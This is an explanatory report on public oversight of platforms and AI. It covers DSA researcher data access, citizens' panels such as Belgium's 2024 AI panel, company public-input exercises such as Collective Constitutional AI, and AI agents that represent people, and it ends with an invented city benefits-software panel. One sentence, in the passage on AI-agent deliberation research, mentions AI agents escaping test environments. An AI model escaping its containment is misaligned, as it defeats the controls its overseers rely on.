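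### Access for researchers

The Commission's FAQ directs researchers who need the underlying content to Article 40 of the DSA. The article lets them ask very large platforms and search engines directly for data that are already public, such as a searchable collection of posts. To get internal data, they need approval from a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because most of the large platforms have their European base there.

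*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for access to platforms' internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must show that they need the data, that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU, and that they will publish the results free of charge. A journalist or a city council therefore can't apply alone. The scheme covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which leaves out most of the 367 platforms in the database.

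The rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, as Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a team's account of applying for TikTok data on 28 October, the day the portal opened. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot project on how such requests should work. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026 that the application failed five of the seven conditions.

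Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained data. The regulators still had not approved any applications in September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Nearly a year after it began, the scheme had added nothing to public knowledge of moderation decisions, though some caution is reasonable when strangers ask for private messages or user profiles.

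According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, so researchers can now use the scheme to apply for OpenAI's internal data on systemic risks. Bruns notes that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the DSA has no category for very large AI services.

### What an open dataset on AI decisions would need

Free downloads let outsiders discover how unreliable the records are, which they could not do with the confidential incident reports that companies send to California. But an open AI dataset designed the same way would probably have the same faults. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. If a law also required banks to publish these explanations without names, a bank could submit "did not meet our lending criteria" 100,000 times, and a rejected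 applicant would learn nothing about whether the bank's software was fair.

Someone would have to verify the records. Trujillo and colleagues propose automatic checks on the transparency reports before publication, which would catch missing fields and wrong language codes. Such checks can't establish whether a human really made a decision marked "not automated", because an inspector needs the company's internal logs to determine that.

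People also need cases they can examine and discuss. An independent body could draw 1,000 decisions at random from each large platform, look at the content, ask the users for their side and decide each case again. If it disagreed with 100 of a platform's 1,000 decisions, it would very likely overturn between 8% and 12% of all the platform's decisions if it reviewed them, whether there were a million or a billion. The public would learn more about the quality of moderation from that figure than from the 3.8 billion records. The body could then publish a few dozen cases, with the users' consent and without identifying details. Reviewers would probably disagree about some of them, such as the mastectomy photograph, and those are the ones most worth discussing.

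Most people will never open the raw files, so they also depend on intermediaries. The website with monthly counts reduced about four terabytes of files to something a reader can use. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe a library that their news site built from the risk assessments and audits that large platforms must publish. Users can ask an AI assistant questions about it, and the assistant returns passages with page numbers so they can check the original. Intermediaries make data easier to find and read, but they can't correct what a platform filed, so a monthly chart of X's statements would be just as misleading as the raw files.

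The Commission may soon rely less on outside groups. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, reports that senior officials have told civil society organisations to expect a smaller role in enforcement cases. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week call for comments on how the DSA has worked, so anyone can propose better checks on the database. The six weeks include the Christmas holidays, and Scott expects the call to change little.

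## Citizens' panels and public input on AI: what evidence they use

The Commission's call for comments on the DSA will mostly attract people who already follow the subject. A *citizens' panel* can reach people who don't, because the organisers usually pick its members by lot and pay them for their time. Members can usually also question experts before they make recommendations. AI companies have tried quicker methods, mostly online votes and surveys. Incident records and registers would be useful in all of these exercises, but participants in those described here seem to have received neither.

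### Sixty Belgians and fifteen demonstrations

From February to April 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, 60 Belgians spent three weekends in Brussels discussing AI. The foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised the panel and chose its theme. According to the Belgian Presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers posted 16,200 invitations and received 1,170 positive replies. They drew the members from those who replied positively so that the panel roughly matched the population by region, language, sex and social background. Half the invitations went to people in less favourable circumstances, who are less likely to volunteer, and young people got extra places. Each member received €320, and parents of young children could use free childcare. Only three people dropped out.

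The panel began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications in fields from health to defence, and experts then answered the members' questions. The organisers avoided an opening presentation on AI because they thought it would impose a "framework" on the discussion. They also left out explanations of how the technology works because they saw the members' expertise as "social and human, not technological".

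Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed all three weekends, criticise these choices in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. Members received no briefing material but were given a list of books, films and television series, which included a book by Microsoft's president and the dystopian series *Black Mirror*. The 40 or more experts came largely from research, consulting and business, and there were no critical voices from trade unions or digital rights groups. The organisers found members too negative about AI in the early sessions, so they changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

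The demonstrations shaped how members saw the subject, so the panel was not neutral even without a briefing. Demonstrations normally show a product working. Fifteen incident records from the same fields would have shown members what happens when such products fail.

The members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 over the three weekends, while their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Nobody surveyed a comparison group, so these figures can't show whether the demonstrations, the experts or something else changed people's minds. But both changes are in the direction one would expect from the evidence the members saw.

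The Belgian panel produced nine "key messages", including that AI should help people at work without replacing them. The organisers had asked for a broad vision instead of specific recommendations. Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, found that many of the messages resembled those of a British panel from November 2023, which suggests that broad questions get similar answers in different countries. The Belgian members approved every message almost unanimously, and their report records the few objections. One member thought the panel knew too little about economics to say anything definitive about it.

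At a closing event in May, officials and companies responded to the messages. A vice-president of the European Commission congratulated the members and called them "innovators", in a speech reproduced by Kurzy.cz. The Belgian presidency's press release, on Press Club, acknowledged that EU policy did not sufficiently cover two of the panel's concerns, deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. But nobody was required to say what they would do about either. One of the organisers told Democracy Technologies that the panel was not meant to replace legislators. That is reasonable, but a government can still owe the panel a written answer to each message.

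The organisers published the report and the average survey scores but kept no recordings from their test of AI transcription. Outsiders therefore depend on written accounts, which sometimes differ. The official report says the transcription worked very well with professional microphones, whereas Petit and Oleart call the test unsuccessful.

### What AI companies have asked the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a *constitution*, a written list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to write an alternative. A survey company selected the participants to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because including them in a pilot had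 caused data problems. The screening also excluded people who might be subject to AI decisions without knowing anything about the technology.

Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. They had instructions, a page of frequently asked questions and 21 sample statements. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained.

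To choose among these, the researchers used software that sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns. It found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

GAC stands for *group-aware consensus*. If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about three quarters of all participants support it. But its GAC score is the product of the two rates, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the study's cut-off of about 0.72, so the statement is not included in the constitution.

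*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If 5% of each group reject a statement because it would harm them, and 95% of the rest accept it, about 90% of each group agrees, the score is about 0.81, and the statement passes.

Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about equally well in mathematics and language. The researchers have no direct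 measure of how closely either model follows its principles. They released the anonymised votes and their code, so anyone can check how they chose the statements.

The researchers excluded a statement that AI should report illegal activity because a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. That makes sense for training, but the participant had raised a question about reporting duties, and the exercise had no way to pass it on to anyone who could answer it.

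OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's published rules. Where the rankings differed, the company considered changing the rules. It adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It released the data but did not ask the participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant.

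During its internal review, OpenAI also considered risks that the participants' examples did not show, such as a permissive rule making mass manipulation easier. It may have been right to do so, but participants could not take into account risks they had seen no evidence of, and the company could then discount their answers for that reason. Records of real manipulation campaigns would have let participants weigh the same concern.

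### Online platforms and AI representatives

Companies and governments are also looking for ways to include more people. In 2025 Washington DC's technology office deployed Deliberation.io, an online platform for public discussion. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, explain that, unlike social media, such platforms may limit how often each person can comment, ask people to engage with others' views before adding their own, and chart the range of opinion. These features stop a few loud users from dominating, but they don't give residents any evidence about the city's software or oblige the city to reply.

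In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues on her behalf with other agents, while another AI drafts the policy. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, first tested it on rules for swarms of AI agents, a topic they chose because of that year's escapes from test environments. The agents represented simulated people, who were so easily satisfied by general statements that each of the 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The ease of agreeing with general statements may also help explain why the Belgians' broad messages met so little opposition.

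The researchers then switched to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities. Each of 746 real people tried three methods: joining a discussion with four AI agents, letting an agent speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The other speakers in the direct discussion were all AI agents, so the study can't show how people would rate having an agent compared with joining a discussion with other people. None of the three methods included a step for examining evidence about real AI systems.

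In a further 5,947 simulated discussions, people got a budget closer to their own preferences if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their wishes in numbers. Telling an agent to rely more on structured logic than on personal stories made no significant difference. In a good deliberation, the quality of an argument should count for more than its length. The researchers recommend using agents cautiously to amplify human input, not to replace it.

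### How much power the public gets

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for how much power an authority hands over, which they call the Democracy Levels. They modelled it partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. In this table, the examples for levels 2, 3 and 5 are invented:

| Level | What happens to the public's conclusions | Example |
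|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority decides alone | A company writes its model's rules without asking anyone |
| 1 | The authority considers them and does what it likes | Collective Constitutional AI |
| 2 | They take effect unless the authority uses a veto procedure set in advance | A council must adopt a panel's rules or veto them on published grounds |
| 3 | They bind the authority, as long as they are feasible | The same council without a veto |
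| 4 | A binding process starts automatically under set conditions | Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes | A permanent citizens' council that controls its own agenda |

Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause of the public's constitution to train a model it released. The exercise remains at level 1 because the company had not agreed in advance how it would accept or reject the results. The Belgian panel and OpenAI's survey would also be at level 1.

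Giving a public process more power doesn't always make it better. The Oversight Board has real power over individual posts, but its members are not a representative sample of the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process as well as its power, including whether participants are representative, have the important information and hear from the people most affected. They warn that giving more power to a badly informed panel could bind an authority to a poor decision. A city that wants to give its panel more power should therefore first improve the evidence the panel receives.

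Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes public deliberation, is more sceptical of company-run exercises. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a talk in which she made three criticisms: the companies set the agenda and often keep key questions off it, the public's input remains advisory, and the methods fall short of established standards, for example when organisers exclude people who know little about AI. She doubts that a process commissioned by the organisation it is supposed to govern can be genuine oversight.

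Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises support her first two points. Both companies asked how a model should behave, not whether they should release it. But the Belgian government also chose its panel's subject and kept the panel's conclusions advisory, so public sponsorship doesn't solve the problem. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Chwalisz puts more hope in local government, where officials know the context and can test and adapt rules quickly.

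Cohen and Suzor want contestation alongside deliberation because people who aren't on a panel also need power. Panel members often lack the knowledge or mandate to speak for absent people, and an AI system may affect new groups after the panel ends. The prospect of a challenge also gives an authority a reason to respond. Besides independent information, people need the ability to organise and a separation of powers, so that the body hearing a challenge isn't the one that made the decision. A tenants' union that can afford a lawyer may therefore protect its members better than a seat on a panel would.

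### Sources that people rarely open

Panel members may not examine the evidence they have, even when it is good. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that helps people read and question AI laws. The site covers 3,653 documents, and its AI assistant answers questions about them with numbered citations that link to the supporting passages.

The researchers asked 24 people with little knowledge of two AI bills to explore them on the site. When asked what they would change, most participants raised practical questions, such as what a bill covered, how its licences would work and who would enforce it. Participants rarely opened the citations but took them as a sign that the answers were well founded.

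This was a small study, and the participants had no decision to make. People responsible for a real recommendation might check more carefully. Still, a city that gives residents a link to its evidence can't assume they have scrutinised it. Residents who opened the citations also wouldn't see what the assistant had missed. On 360 test questions, the assistant's search found about 83% of the relevant passages on average, so an answer could cite a bill accurately but omit an exception in another section.

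The questions are encouraging because people who asked whom a rule covered and who would enforce it wanted information that a case record can provide. A panel could make two members responsible for checking important claims by opening the source behind each one and reading the passage aloud.

### An illustration: reviewing a city's benefits software

The city, the panel and all the figures in this example are invented.

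A city uses software to recommend whether to approve or refuse applications for benefits, and a caseworker makes each final decision. The city handles 12,000 applications a year and refuses 3,000. It has a standing panel of 24 residents chosen by lot, and replaces a third of them each year. At least six members must have claimed benefits. The municipal ombudsman runs the panel, so the benefits office doesn't control the panel's evidence.

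The benefits office suggests asking the panel how the office could explain refusals more clearly. An advice centre wants to ask whether the city should scrap the software. The council must decide by 1 March whether to renew the contract, so the ombudsman proposes asking, "Should the city keep using this software, and if so, for which applicants and on what conditions?" The panel can amend the wording, and any group that collects 200 signatures can add an option. The benefits office can comment but can't remove an option.

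The members get three pieces of evidence, each with a one-page summary. The register entry lists the software's purpose, data sources, legal basis and number of decisions. The error rate is blank, as it often is in such entries. The ombudsman has grouped the year's 180 complaints by problem and by type of applicant. People with irregular pay, such as seasonal workers, made 27 of them (15%), although they are 8% of applicants. The ombudsman warns that other groups may complain less often than they have reason to.

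The members also read two full case records, with the applicants' consent and without their names. The ombudsman drew one at random from the complaints about irregular pay. It concerned a hotel worker who was refused because the software had treated her best month as her normal income. The city took eleven weeks to correct the refusal, and she borrowed money for rent in the meantime. The other record, drawn at random from all decisions, concerned a father of two who got his money in six days. He would probably have waited five weeks before the city had the software.

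**Disputed facts.** The benefits office says the system is wrong 0.8% of the time, because caseworkers corrected 96 of the 12,000 decisions. The advice centre says 20%, because 12 of the 60 seasonal workers it helped after a refusal had been eligible. The members can't settle this by discussion, so they ask the ombudsman to check a random sample of refusals against payslips and bank statements:

| Applicants | Refused in the year | Files checked | Wrongly refused | Estimate for the year |
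|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pay | 400 | 100 | 15 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 2,600 | 100 | 2 | 52 |

The estimates add up to 112 wrong refusals, about 0.9% of all 12,000 decisions, so the office's figure was close. But about 15% of refusals in the smaller group were wrong, so the advice centre also had reason to worry; the two sides had divided by different numbers. The samples are small, so the true rate for irregular pay could easily be anywhere from 9% to 21%, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between the groups.

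The panel then has to judge whether faster payments for most people justify these errors. Members might disagree about that even if they agreed on every number.

**Keeping the smaller group visible.** One member proposes keeping the software and adding a clearer explanation to each refusal. The proposal wins by 19 votes to 5, but all three members with irregular pay vote against it. If the panel treated those three as a separate group, the group-aware score would be zero:

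19/21 × 0/3 = 0

A low score triggers another round of discussion rather than a veto, because a veto would let three people block anything. The round starts with the objectors' reasons. The hotel worker and a representative of the advice centre also speak, since three members can't represent every seasonal worker in the city.

The panel eventually recommends keeping the software for most applicants. For people with irregular pay, the software could still recommend approval, but a caseworker would assess any possible refusal from scratch until the supplier fixed the income calculation. At an hour each, 400 such cases would take about a quarter of one caseworker's year. The panel adopts this version by 21 votes to 3. Its report includes the separate error rates and the dissenters' argument that the city should suspend the software altogether.

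The council has 60 days to reply to the panel by accepting, amending or rejecting each recommendation. It must give reasons that address the evidence, answer the dissenters, name the official responsible for any change and set a date. If it misses the deadline, the recommendations take effect, which puts the panel at level 2 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. The city links the reply to the software's register entry. Six months later, the ombudsman checks another 100 refusals for people with irregular pay. Applicants can still appeal or sue, and the advice centre can campaign against the whole arrangement.

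Governments should be precise about what they promise a citizens' panel. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) describes the French citizens' convention on climate, in which 150 people produced 149 proposals. The president had promised to submit these "without a filter" to parliament, a referendum or direct implementation, but the government's 2021 law weakened several of the main ones. An elected government may have good reasons to depart from a panel's advice, so it would do better to promise and give a reasoned answer to every proposal than to promise full acceptance and back down.

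### Vivid cases, captured experts and cost

The hotel worker's story could influence the panel more than the figures do. Random selection prevents an organiser from choosing the saddest case, but a randomly chosen case can still be unusual. Enríquez and colleagues describe a related error, *correlation neglect*, in which people treat repeated information as independent evidence. Ten news stories about one wrongful refusal may feel like ten refusals. The ombudsman should therefore count events rather than articles and show, beside the record, how common each type of case is.

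Removing the cases would be worse, because the table of errors doesn't show that a correction can take eleven weeks or what a family has to do in the meantime. The city could also test how much the order of evidence matters by giving half the members the case records first and the other half the figures first, then comparing their views before they meet.

Expert capture is harder to prevent, because whoever chooses the speakers can influence the outcome without saying anything false. Some members of the French climate convention felt that experts were steering them. Petit and Oleart observed a 150-person panel on virtual worlds that the European Commission held in 2023. An expert from the carmaker Renault spoke, and the organisers played a promotional video about the company's "industrial metaverse" without offering a critical view. One participant still asked in the final session what the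 metaverse was.

Panels need experts to explain the software and check the files. In the invented city, the benefits office and the advice centre could each choose half the speakers, and every speaker would disclose who pays them. The ombudsman would publish any later change to the list, with a reason. Belgium's organisers could still have changed their speakers under this rule, but the panel's members would have known why.

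Cost is the most practical objection. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues, and trained facilitators, careful sampling and venues make it expensive to hold many of them. The Belgian organisers sent 270 letters for each place on the panel. Members' fees were a modest part of the effort, at most €19,200 in total, or about €53 per member per day. At that rate, fees for a two-day meeting of the invented city's panel would be about €2,560. Checking 200 files and preparing the evidence would probably cost much more, but a well-run benefits office should be checking samples of its refusals anyway.

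AI could lower the cost by summarising complaints, but Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views. A model might reduce the 27 complaints about irregular pay to a line about "problems with income", and the panel would not learn which applicants were affected. A person should check each summary against the original complaints.

Even then, a city can't hold a panel on every piece of software. Ovadya and colleagues suggest the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects people who can't easily opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Benefits software meets that test, unlike most tools that summarise council minutes. The Dutch city with 20 registered systems could review two or three a year. It should choose some because of complaints and at least one at random, since the people harmed by a system may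 not have complained.
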